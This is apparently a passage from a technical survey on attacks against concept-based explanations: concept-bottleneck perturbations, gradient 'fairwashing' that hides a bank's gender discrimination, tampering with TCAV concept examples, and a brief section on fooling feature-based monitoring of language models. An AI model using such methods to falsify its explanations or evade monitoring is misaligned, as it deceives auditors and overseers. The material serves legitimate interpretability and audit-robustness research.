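Suppose a bird has the value 0.9 for "curved beak" and 0.2 for "long legs". The weights for "hawk" are $(2,0)$ and those for "crane" are $(0,1)$, so the hawk output is 1.8 and the crane output is 0.2, a difference of 1.6. The formula gives $\delta = (-0.64, 0.32)$, which has a length of about 0.72. Adding it changes the two values to 0.26 and 0.52 and makes both outputs 0.52. Any further movement in the same direction changes the prediction from hawk to crane.

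Sridhar trained a model on 15 bird species with 312 concepts and found that a change with an average length of 0.46 was enough, which is no more than moving one concept value halfway across its range. The paper's defence, SPECTRA, rewards longer minimal changes by adding a term with strength $\lambda$ to the training objective.

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Reported length of the change |
|---|---|---|
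| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36.8 million |

The paper's summary says that the defence raises the length from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2 percentage points of the original, but no single setting does both. The setting that gives a length of 4,250 lowers accuracy by more than 10 points, and the setting that lowers accuracy by about 2 points gives a length of 14.3.

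The larger lengths also can't measure the shortest change to the concept values that alters the predicted class. Every concept value lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 values are never more than $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. Unless the model gives every bird the same label, replacing a bird's concept values with those of a bird from another predicted class changes the prediction, so the shortest change that works can't exceed 17.7. Even a length of 14.3 is implausible, because typical birds from different classes would have to differ in more than 200 of the 312 concepts.

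The likely cause is how Sridhar computes the change for models with many classes. The main procedure makes the target class beat every other class by exactly the same small margin, which forces all the others into a tie. An attacker does not need that tie, and creating it can take a far longer change than reaching the target alone. Training can therefore increase the reported length without making the model harder to attack.

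This objection doesn't affect the finding that the undefended model is vulnerable, because if a change of length 0.46 succeeds, the shortest successful change is no longer than that. But the attacker still has to produce the change by altering an image. Sridhar proves that if no pixel change of length 1 can move the concept values by more than $L$, then a concept change of length $\|\delta\|$ needs a pixel change of length at least $\|\delta\|/L$. This minimum doesn't show that any image produces the change, and it rules out very little when $L$ is large. To connect concept changes to images, the paper shows two photographs of albatrosses whose alteration changed the undefended model's answer but not the defended one's.

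### Geometric and semantic changes

Researchers disagree about whether a concept bottleneck makes a model more robust. Sinha and colleagues found the concepts fragile, but Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found that some bottleneck models kept their accuracy better than ordinary networks under weak and moderate attacks. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that the findings differ because Rasheed and colleagues tested the predicted class and Sinha and colleagues tested the concepts.

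To compare the two kinds of model fairly, Zhang and colleagues altered images with a generator, a network that produces an image from a list of random numbers. Their generator has its own concept layer, so it allows two kinds of change. A geometric change adds a little noise to the random numbers, which changes the whole image slightly. A semantic change switches chosen concepts on or off before the image is produced.

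They gave the resulting pictures to an ordinary ResNet-50 and to a bottleneck model built on the same network, and measured how often each model changed its answer. They used only pictures on which the two models had agreed beforehand. The bottleneck model was post-hoc, meaning it adds a concept layer to an already trained network, using directions much like CAVs. Someone who tampers with the concept examples for such a model could therefore corrupt its predictions as well as its explanations.

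| Change to the picture | Birds, ordinary | Birds, bottleneck | RIVAL-10, ordinary | RIVAL-10, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric, size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric, size 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Semantic, 1 concept | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Semantic, 5 concepts | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.72% | 0.73% |
| Semantic, 10 concepts | 90.0% | 90.4% | 6.22% | 6.13% |

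The bottleneck model changed its answer slightly more often on birds at every size tested, so the bottleneck gave no protection but did little harm. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference at five concepts was statistically significant.

Both models' predicted classes were stable on RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes and 18 concepts. The largest geometric change switched more than 8 of the 18 concepts on average, yet almost no picture changed class. Someone who relies on the concepts therefore cannot treat a stable class as evidence that the concepts are stable too, a gap that Sinha and colleagues exploited.

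The high rates for birds also need careful interpretation because bird species can look very similar. A change to the generator may produce a picture of a different species, and a model that changes its answer may then be right. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added classes to RIVAL-10, where both models were generally more stable if the added classes were unlike the existing ones. The bottleneck model tended to match or slightly outperform the ordinary one under geometric and mild semantic changes, but became more sensitive when many concepts changed.

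The number of concepts had a less predictable effect. With 27 concepts, the largest semantic change altered the bottleneck model's answers in 9.29% of cases and the ordinary model's in 9.42%. With 36 concepts, the figures were 3.11% and 2.65%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changes to redundant concepts may have no effect on a model, but that a longer list also adds correlated concepts that can disrupt it. The differences are small, so I would not rely much on either explanation.

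These changes were random. Zhang and colleagues let an attacker search for the worst change on the bird images. The bottleneck model withstood attacks on the generator's random numbers better than the ordinary model did, but it withstood attacks on the generator's concepts less well.

They also computed guarantees with randomized smoothing, which adds noise many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two most common answers appear with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the answer cannot change within a distance of

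$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big) ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the safe distance is about 0.13. On birds, the ordinary model generally had the larger safe distance against geometric changes. On the original RIVAL-10, the two were nearly identical. The guarantee covers the class only, so the concepts can still change within that distance.

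### Features in language models

In language models, the nearest counterpart to a concept layer is often a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers look at the texts that activate each direction and give it a name, such as "legal language". As with TCAV, researchers add the names after the language model is trained, and the model does not need them to produce its answer.

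A small change to a prompt could switch a named feature on or off without changing the model's answer, which would mislead anyone who monitors the model through its features. A 2026 study by Li, Srinivas and colleagues examined how robust these features are to adversarial inputs. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that highly interpretable representations can still be fragile.

### Changing a model's gradients but not its answers

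The owner of a network can falsify explanations without altering any images. Heo and colleagues showed this in 2019 by retraining image classifiers so that their saliency maps changed but their accuracy fell only slightly. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) report in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that their method could move the most relevant pixels to other positions or increase the total relevance of a chosen region.

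Anders and colleagues explain why this is possible. An image with $D$ pixel values is a point in $D$-dimensional space, but real images fill only a thin surface in that space, since most combinations of pixel values are noise. Training fixes the network's outputs on the surface but barely constrains how they change away from it. A gradient, however, describes the change in every direction, and most directions lead off the surface.

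Their theorem makes this precise. Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions. For any model $M$ with bounded gradients and any target explanation $r$, there is another model $\tilde{M}$ that gives exactly the same outputs on the whole surface, while its gradient satisfies

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(\nabla_i \tilde{M}(x) - r_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D} .$$

The proof splits the gradient into two parts. The $d$ components along the surface must stay fixed because they describe how the outputs change from one real image to the next. The attacker can set the other $D-d$ components equal to those of the target. After suitable scaling, each of the $d$ fixed components adds at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, which gives the limit of $d/D$ on the average. If images with 1,000 pixel values varied along only 10 directions, the average squared error would be at most 0.01.

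The paper illustrates the idea with a bank that decides on loans. Its model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so an explanation based on gradients exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. Taxes are always 40% of income, so the expression $0.4 \cdot \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant. The bank adds 1,000 times this expression to the model. No decision changes, but the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so in the explanation the bank appears to base its decisions almost entirely on income and taxes.

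The manipulation deceives someone who reads the gradient, but not someone who changes an applicant's gender and runs the model again. Gender is either 1 or −1, so switching it changes the output by 1.8 both before and after the manipulation.

For neural networks, Anders and colleagues find the altered model by training. They minimise

$$\sum_i \|M(x_i) - \tilde{M}(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \|\nabla \tilde{M}(x_i) - r\|^2 ,$$

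where the first sum keeps the outputs the same and the second pulls the explanations towards the target. The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. As a target, they used a picture of the number 42.

The method worked on three standard image datasets. The altered networks produced maps that clearly showed a 42, with a structural similarity to the target of around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Classification accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The results held on test images the attacker had not used for training, and a single altered network could manipulate the maps from three different gradient-based methods. This is much stronger evidence than the theorem, which shows that a suitable model exists but not that anyone can find it.

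### What this means for TCAV

Slack and colleagues left open whether gradient-based explanations have weaknesses like those of LIME and SHAP. Those that score individual pixels clearly do. Anders and colleagues did not test TCAV, so the rest of the argument is an inference from their theorem.

TCAV takes its gradient with respect to the activations at a middle layer $l$. The activations of real zebra photographs probably also fill only a small part of that layer's space. The owner can therefore change the part of the network after layer $l$ so that it computes the same logits at the zebra activations but responds differently to a step away from them. If the CAV points away from the zebra activations, the TCAV score changes too.

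The worked example shows how this could happen. All five zebra photographs have a second coordinate of 1. Suppose the owner adds the term

$$3 \cdot (\text{second coordinate} - 1)$$

to the zebra logit near the zebra activations, and lets it fade to nothing further away. The term is zero for all five photographs, so their outputs stay the same. But each gradient gains 3 in its second entry. The derivatives for "dotted" were −1, −1, −2, 0 and −1, and now they are 2, 2, 1, 3 and 2.

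| Concept | Sign-count before | Sign-count after | Magnitude before | Magnitude after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotted | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Striped | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Striped relative to dotted | 0.8 | 0 | 1.56 | −0.57 |

The score for "dotted" rises from the lowest possible value to the highest. The score for "striped" stays the same because its CAV, $(1,0)$, runs along the line on which the zebra photographs lie, and the owner can't change the derivative in that direction without also changing the outputs for real zebras. Using a relative score doesn't prevent the manipulation, because the relative CAV contains the direction for dots. Stripes now seem to count for less than dots in every zebra photograph.

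This is an illustration with two numbers per image, and I made the zebras line up neatly. In a real network, the owner would have to train the altered part, for instance by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(\tilde{h}(a_i) - h(a_i)\big)^2 + \gamma \sum_i \big(\nabla \tilde{h}(a_i) \cdot v - r\big)^2 ,$$

where $h$ computes the original logit from an activation, $\tilde{h}$ is its altered version, $a_i$ is the activation of the $i$th explained image, $v$ is the CAV and $r$ is the derivative the owner wants. In one respect this is an easier task than the one Anders and colleagues solved. They had to control the relevance of every pixel, whereas TCAV needs only one number per image, and the sign-count score needs only its sign.

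In other respects it is harder, because the model must also keep its outputs on other images, such as those of dotted textures, and some of these may have activations close to those of zebras. The owner also has to guess which concept the auditor will ask about. Guessing the exact pictures matters less, because two good sets of dotted pictures should give similar CAVs. Bringing independent concept examples therefore protects an auditor against tampering with the pictures, but the auditor would probably still get the false score.

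Anders and colleagues propose estimating the directions in which real data vary and keeping only the part of the explanation that lies along them. This removes the freedom that the manipulation exploits. Explanations of the original and altered networks then looked much alike, and they remained considerably harder to manipulate even when the attacker trained against the new method directly. Estimating the directions took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, and the researchers describe larger datasets such as ImageNet as a challenge.

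In the worked example, the same correction would leave the CAV for stripes unchanged and reduce the CAV for dots to zero, so TCAV could not produce a score for dots. That may be the right outcome, because the zebra photographs do not vary in the dots direction, and the original score of 0 therefore also depended on behaviour they did not test. Pictures of zebras with dots painted on them would test that behaviour. At an activation of $(4,2)$, which is close enough to the real zebras for the added term to apply in full, the altered network's zebra logit would be 3 higher than the original's.

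## Score changes that need no attacker

An analyst who computes a TCAV score twice, on the same network and with unaltered images, will often get two different numbers, partly because each run draws new comparison images at random. The score also depends on the analyst's choices, such as which layer to test and where to find the concept examples. Tampering adds a deliberate error to these sources of variation. More runs reduce the effect of chance, but a poor choice or an altered set of concept examples shifts every run in the same direction.

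### How much the concept vector varies between runs

Wenkmann and Garreau measured how much the CAV changes with the random choice of comparison images. They kept the concept examples fixed, repeatedly drew sets of $N$ comparison images, and summed the variances of the CAV's entries.

For a difference of means, only the comparison mean varies, so this sum is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/N$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the comparison activations and the trace, tr, adds up the variances on its diagonal. In the worked example, the difference between the striped and random means is $(3,0)$. If the activations of the random photographs have a standard deviation of 1.5 in each direction, each entry of that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.21 with 50 photographs and 0.021 with 5,000.

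Logistic regression, a classifier that predicts the probability of "concept", has no such simple formula. For this case, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, V) .$$

For large $N$, the CAV $v_N$ scatters around a fixed vector $v_\infty$ in a bell-shaped cloud with covariance $V/N$. Ten times as many comparison images give a tenth of the variance. The proof needs four assumptions:

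- The comparison images surround the concept. In every direction from the average concept activation, a minimum share of them lies at least a short distance away.
- The classifier's baseline odds of answering "concept" shrink in proportion to $1/N$, as the share of concept examples in the data does.
- The CAV approaches one fixed vector as $N$ grows.
- Very large activations are rare, as they are if the activations are bounded or follow a bell curve.

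The theorem depends most on its third assumption. It gives how fast the CAV converges but assumes that it does converge. It also doesn't establish whether $v_\infty$ represents the concept.

The experiments covered image, tabular, and text data, as well as models that combine images with text, with $N$ between 10 and 300. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted a curve of the form $a/N + b$ to the results. The table shows the fits for three texture concepts at one layer of ResNet-50, and the fitted values at both ends of the range of $N$.

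| Method | Fitted variability | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Linear SVM | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

If the variance fell exactly as $1/N$, each value in the last column would be a thirtieth of the one before it. The difference of means comes fairly close, with a 21-fold drop. The variance drops 7-fold for logistic regression and by only about a third for the SVM. Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance falls roughly as $1/N$ for every method, which seems to overstate the SVM's improvement. The original TCAV software uses an SVM by default, so users who keep this default may gain little from extra comparison images.

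### Why the score can keep changing

A sign-count score can be unstable even when the CAV is almost stable, because a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of a derivative close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau call the images with such derivatives "borderline points".

Suppose the fifth zebra photograph in the worked example has the gradient $(0,1)$. Its derivative is then the second entry of the CAV, which varies around zero. The score is 1.0 in the half of runs where the derivative is positive and 0.8 in the half where it is negative. With 5,000 comparison images the derivative is much smaller than with 50, but it is still positive half the time, so the score's standard deviation stays at 0.1. The magnitude score does not have this problem, because a tiny derivative adds almost nothing to the average.

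Explaining more photographs may not make the score more stable. Each run uses the same CAV for every photograph, so the directional derivatives of photographs with similar gradients change sign together. If a fifth of 1,000 zebra photographs had the gradient $(0,1)$, the score would still vary between 0.8 and 1.0 from run to run.

With enough comparison images, the variance disappears unless the derivative is exactly zero. With a gradient of $(0.01, 1)$, the derivative would eventually settle on a positive sign, but it would be positive in only 56% of runs with 50 comparison images, and reaching 98% would take 10,000. For an analyst with a few hundred images, a derivative near zero is therefore as much of a problem as one of exactly zero.

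The fitted curves also give the standard deviation of the sign-count score between single runs, which the table shows at $N = 300$ for three of the networks. The text network classifies film reviews, with groups of adjectives as concepts. The tabular network predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000.

| Concepts and network | Trained classifier | Its standard deviation | With difference of means |
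|---|---|---|---|
| Textures, ResNet-50 | SVM | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Adjectives, BERT | Logistic regression | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| "Female", income network | SVM | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| "Male", income network | SVM | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The last column has one fit for both sexes. A standard deviation of 0.32 is very large for a score between 0 and 1, and the concept is the kind that a fairness audit would test. A single run could easily reverse the auditor's conclusion.

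Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the levelling-off largely to borderline points, but the last column suggests that these are only part of the explanation. Changing the fitting method does not alter the network or the explained data, yet it cuts the standard deviation by a factor of about three or four. Much of the remaining variation in the other column probably comes from trained classifiers whose CAVs have not stabilised.

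### What averaging can fix

If the scores of $s$ independent runs each have variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2/s$. Averaging 100 runs would reduce the standard deviation of the score for "male" in the income network from 0.32 to 0.03. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed the trend on images by dividing 2,000 comparison photographs into more and more subsets.

For a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs with a modest number of comparison images each, rather than one run with all of them. For a stable direction, for example to steer a model, they recommend the difference of means with as many comparison images as is practical. Schmalwasser and colleagues also found this method to be about 46 times faster on average. The right numbers differ between networks, layers and software, so Wenkmann and Garreau advise working them out separately for each.

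The average of many small runs is stable, but it may differ from the score of one large run because noise in the CAV pulls each photograph's contribution towards one half. The photograph with gradient $(0.01,1)$ counts as positive in 56% of the runs with 50 comparison images, so the average over many such runs approaches $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.56 \approx 0.91$. A single run with a very large comparison set gives 1.0. Two analysts who both average 500 runs can disagree if they used different values of $N$, so they should report $N$ with any published score.

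### The choice of layer

Averaging over comparison images also leaves the effect of the layer untouched. Nicolson and colleagues define when CAVs in two layers mean the same thing to the network. Let $q$ be the part of the network that turns activations at one layer into activations at a later one. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if

$$q(a + v_1) = q(a) + v_2$$

for the activation $a$ of every input. Adding the concept early must have the same effect as adding it late.

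They prove that a smooth $q$ can satisfy this only if it is the sum of a linear function and a periodic function with period $v_1$. Real networks are very unlikely to have this form. For instance, many of their layers replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose $v_1$ adds 2 to one number just before that step. The output rises from 1 to 3 if the number was 1, but only from 0 to 1 if it was −1, and no single $v_2$ can add 2 in one case and 1 in the other.

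A single exception breaks the definition, so the proof doesn't show that the scores will differ much. Nicolson and colleagues measured the gap between the two sides of the equation for "striped" in ResNet-50. The gap was smaller than for CAVs made from random images, but it stayed above zero even when they optimised $v_2$ to close it. CAVs from different layers are therefore related but not interchangeable.

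The scores can differ between layers. For tigers and leopards, scores at the penultimate layer tested indicated that stripes had a positive influence, while scores at earlier layers indicated no sensitivity to stripes. The linear classifiers for stripes were more than 96% accurate at every layer, so their accuracy was no reason to prefer one layer's result.

To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues took the share $p$ of layers whose score lies above that of random CAVs and computed $|2p-1|$. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence, 0 if they split evenly, and 0.5 if two of eight layers contradict the other six. The average was 0.87 for 96 pairs of concept and class in ResNet-50, and 0.84 for 690 pairs in a network trained on their synthetic dataset, Elements. The layers therefore agree well for most pairs, but 14% of the ResNet-50 pairs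 and 23% of the Elements pairs had a value of 0.5 or less.

### Concepts that come with other concepts

Elements lets researchers control which concepts occur together. Each image contains four shapes, and there is a class for every combination of colour, shape and texture, so an accurate network must represent all three. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV for one concept entangled with a second concept if it also separates examples of the second from comparison images. In symbols, $v_1$ is entangled with concept 2 if

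$$a^+ \cdot v_1 > a^- \cdot v_1$$

for every activation $a^+$ of an example of concept 2 and every activation $a^-$ of one of its comparison images.

In the version where only triangles could be red, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were only slightly similar, yet "red" scored high for striped triangles. In another version, where all red shapes were triangles and all triangles were red, the two CAVs were nearly as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for a single concept. An analyst can't separate the influences of the two concepts in such a network, however good the concept examples are.

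Scores are also harder to interpret when concepts exclude each other. Each shape in Elements has only one colour, and the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from the CAVs for "green" and "blue". A high score for "red" may therefore partly reflect that green lowers the network's output for the class.

Similar links occur between concepts in photographs. In ResNet-50, the CAV for "sidewalk" resembled those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The link with hedges may have come from the examples, since many of the hedge pictures showed a hedge beside a path.

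### Where the concept appears in the picture

The activations of a convolutional layer preserve position, so a CAV for such a layer has a separate part for each region of the image. Nicolson and colleagues measure the length of each part, which shows how much that region can contribute to the derivative. When stripes appeared only on the left of the concept examples, most of the CAV's weight was on the left. The CAV represented "stripes on the left", although an analyst might well have named it "striped".

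CAVs for concepts in specific positions can be used to test whether a network treats those positions differently. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the concept "stripes on the left" scored high, while "stripes on the right" often scored no differently from random CAVs. The network correctly treated the two positions differently, which an ordinary CAV would not have shown.

Single CAVs for "striped" also favoured some regions when the concept examples had no positional bias. The favoured regions changed with each new comparison set, and the average over 30 runs showed no regional preference. When the concept examples had a positional bias, averaging did not remove it.

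### Comparison images that change the concept

In the melanoma network, the choice of comparison images changed what a CAV represented. Nicolson and colleagues used 70 examples per concept and 30 comparison sets. When the comparison images had no vascular structures, the CAVs for regular and irregular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11, although the concepts are opposites.

Shared comparison images can make the CAVs for regular and irregular vascular structures similar, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two numbers describe each image, the first for how visible the vascular structures are and the second for how regular they look. Regular examples have mean $(2,1)$, irregular ones $(2,-1)$, and images without vascular structures $(0,0)$. If the images without structures serve as the comparison, the CAVs point along $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ and have a cosine similarity of 0.6,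 because both mostly represent the visibility of vascular structures. If the comparison images are instead random and have mean $(1,0)$, the CAVs point along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the similarity is 0.

The usual checks showed little sign of a problem. Many scores were consistent across layers, and irregular features scored high for the malignant class, as a doctor would expect.

Nicolson and colleagues also tested three features that a network should ignore, including black borders and rulers. Linear classifiers detected these features with accuracies of 80 to 90%. But the CAV for black borders gave most of its weight to the top of the image, which suggested a bias in the examples. Flipping the examples at random improved the accuracy and made more of the scores significant. The score for "ruler" was above that of random CAVs at one layer and below it at another, although the accuracies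 differed by less than one percentage point. After thirty runs per layer, it was still unclear whether rulers made the network more likely to predict melanoma.

### Two honest collections of examples

The concept examples may matter even more. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two public collections of labelled images, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103), to explain a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each of 32 concepts that occur in both collections, they trained one CAV on each collection and compared the two.

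The average cosine similarity was only about 0.08, an angle of about 85 degrees. The linear classifiers still ranked an image with the concept above one without it about 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal.

| Concept | Cosine similarity | Angle between the CAVs | Correct ranking, Pascal | Correct ranking, ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.024 | 91° | 82.8% | 92.6% |
| Bag | 0.006 | 90° | 75.4% | 79.4% |
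| Pole | 0.059 | 87° | 79.3% | 89.0% |
| Box | 0.086 | 85° | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 75° | 93.0% | 96.6% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is the difference between the collections. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but in 0.5% of ADE20k images. Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room.

They did not compute TCAV scores, and two CAVs almost at right angles can still give derivatives with the same sign. But they used the network's penultimate layer, where the sign-count score of a single CAV is always 0 or 1, so if two collections give different scores there, one score is 0 and the other is 1. How often that happens is unknown.

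Other concept methods did give conflicting explanations. One describes each class by the concepts that best predict it. It described "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards when used with ADE20k, but by playthings and roads when used with Pascal. Another method names individual neurons, and it gave about half of the 123 neurons tested very different names with the two collections. For example, it named one neuron a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

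Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data. To check the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on each collection to imitate the original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions on 75.7% of the images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. The features did not change, so the mismatches come from the images. Neither collection represents the training data well, and Pascal is worse.

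### More runs around a wrong value

Suppose each run gives a score with expected value $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $T_0$ be the long-run average with honest examples. The average $\bar{T}$ of $s$ runs then has an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{T} - T_0)^2\big] = (\mu - T_0)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s} .$$

More runs shrink the second term, the variance. The first term is the squared bias, and it doesn't depend on $s$ at all.

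Altered concept examples bias the scores because every run uses them. In the worked example, the untargeted attack lowers the score of "striped" from 0.8 to 0.4. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.15, the analyst sees the following on average.

| Runs | 95% interval | Test statistic against 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 to 0.49 | −2.1 |
| 50 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −4.7 |
| 500 | 0.39 to 0.41 | −14.9 |

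With 10 runs, the result just misses significance at the 5% level, because a t-test on so few runs requires a statistic of about 2.3. With 500 runs, the analyst is almost certain that stripes count against the classification "zebra". Adding runs narrows the interval around the wrong value and never brings it near 0.8.

More comparison images per run have the same limitation. By an equation in the proof by Wenkmann and Garreau, the limiting CAV for logistic regression satisfies

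$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Z e^{v_\infty \cdot Z}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{v_\infty \cdot Z}\big]} = \bar{x} - \frac{\lambda}{n}\, v_\infty .$$

Here $Z$ is the activation of a random comparison image, $\bar{x}$ the mean activation of the $n$ concept examples, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty on long vectors. The left side is a weighted mean of the comparison activations, with more weight on those further along $v_\infty$. If these activations follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_N$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the solution is

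$$v_\infty = \Big(\Sigma + \frac{\lambda}{n} I\Big)^{-1} (\bar{x} - \mu_N) .$$

The vector that the CAV converges to depends on the concept examples only through their mean and their number. An attacker can therefore change this vector by shifting the mean, and can leave some pictures unchanged if the others shift far enough.

Testing against random CAVs doesn't reveal the bias either, because it compares the supplied images with chance, not with real stripes. Random CAVs separate one random set of images from another, so tampering with the stripe images doesn't affect them. If the altered stripes' effect on the class still differs clearly from that of random images, the false score passes the test. If the attack has made the effect indistinguishable from chance, the score fails, and the analyst may conclude that the network ignores stripes.

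Whether an error counts as bias or variance depends on what changes between runs. An analyst who draws a new subset of concept examples for each run will see some of the variation that those examples cause. Wenkmann and Garreau did this and found that larger subsets gave steadier CAVs. But if someone has altered the whole pool, every subset contains altered pictures, and the runs will still give consistently wrong scores. The same happens without an attacker if the pool has a bias in position or differs from the network's training data.

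### Cover for tampering

Normal variation between runs also makes tampering harder to notice. Suppose an attack lowers a score by 0.4. Single runs for textures in ResNet-50 have a standard deviation of 0.06, so the drop is nearly seven standard deviations, and anyone who knew the usual score would notice it. For "male" in the income network, the same drop is 1.25 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one in nine runs without an attack would be at least that far below the average.

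An auditor can check this excuse by repeating the test. Over 100 runs, the average for "male" would have a standard deviation of 0.03, so chance could no longer explain a drop of 0.4.

An excuse based on choices is harder to rule out. Suppose a company's concept examples give "female" a low score and the auditor's examples give it a high one. The company can reply that the two sets come from different sources, and point to the two public collections whose CAVs were almost unrelated. It can say that its preferred layer is as good as the auditor's. It can also say that its pictures had merely lost some quality, since plain noise lowered the score of "striped" from 0.90 to 0.62 at one layer of GoogLeNet. Any of these explanations may be true. More runs would only confirm that the two scores differ, so the auditor would need evidence other than the scores, such as the original image files.

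But if the company's excuse is valid, and example sets chosen in good faith can produce such different scores, then the low score from its own set is weak evidence that the network does not use gender.

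## Defences and ways to detect tampering

An attack on the concept examples works by changing the CAVs, so most defences try to make the CAVs harder to change. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) merges the CAVs from several layers into one "global" vector, mainly to stop a concept's score from varying between layers. The paper also tests the method against a token-pushing attack.

### Merging the CAVs from several layers

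An analyst can't simply average CAVs from different layers, because the layers produce lists of different lengths and represent a concept in different ways. He and colleagues therefore train the merged vector in three stages:

1. **Compress.** Each layer gets an autoencoder, a small network that squeezes the layer's CAVs to a fixed length (4,096 numbers for GoogLeNet) and then rebuilds them. Training makes the rebuilt CAV point in nearly the same direction as the original.
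2. **Align.** A second network adjusts the short vectors. It makes those for the same concept similar across layers, and unlike vectors that separate one random set of images from another. A penalty keeps each vector close to what it was before.
3. **Fuse.** A third network combines the vectors from all layers into one. The autoencoders expand this vector into a CAV for each layer, which then gives a sign-count score in the usual way.

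If $s_l$ is the score at layer $l$, the third stage minimises

$$3\,\mathrm{Var}(s_1, \dots, s_L) + \big(1 - \cos(\tilde{v}_l, v_l)\big) .$$

The first term is small when all layers give similar scores. The second is small when layer $l$'s CAV after fusing, $\tilde{v}_l$, points in the same direction as its CAV after aligning, $v_l$.

With no attacker present, the scores vary much less between layers. For the concept "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of the score across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019.

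For the attack, He and colleagues altered the dotted pictures so that their activations at the layer mixed5a moved towards those of striped pictures.

| Method | mixed5a, before | mixed5a, after | All layers, before | All layers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Fused vector | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The defence clearly weakened the attack. Without an attack, "striped" averages 0.78 with ordinary TCAV and 0.70 with the fused vector. The attack therefore closed about nine tenths of the gap between dots and stripes with ordinary TCAV, but only about half with the fused vector.

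Half is still enough to change the standard reading of the fused score, from dots counting against a zebra to dots having no consistent effect. The fused score also rose more on average (0.16) than at the attacked layer (0.11), so fusing may weaken the damage but spread it to other layers.

The test covers one concept, one class and one attacked layer, and the results come without margins of error. The attack also took no account of the defence. An attacker who expected fused vectors could push each picture towards the target at every layer at once, by minimising

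$$\sum_l \frac{\| f_l(x_i + \delta) - \mu_l \|}{\| f_l(x_i) - \mu_l \|} ,$$

where $\mu_l$ is the average activation of the striped pictures at layer $l$. Every term starts at 1, so no layer dominates because of its size. The same small change to the pixels would have to work at all layers, which makes the task harder, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### When the layers agree on a wrong score

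The variance term rewards agreement between layers whether or not the scores are right. Suppose an attack lowers a score from 0.8 to 0.4 at one layer out of four. The variance is then 0.03, and training will push it towards zero. If the attack lowers the score to 0.4 at all four layers, the variance is already zero, so the term does not correct the scores.

He et al. saw an extreme case of this when they removed the penalties that keep the vectors close to the originals. The scores of "striped" for zebras collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer, making them consistent but useless. The penalties prevent this collapse by keeping the fused vector close to CAVs computed from the supplied pictures. If someone has altered those pictures, the penalties therefore help preserve the effect of the alteration.

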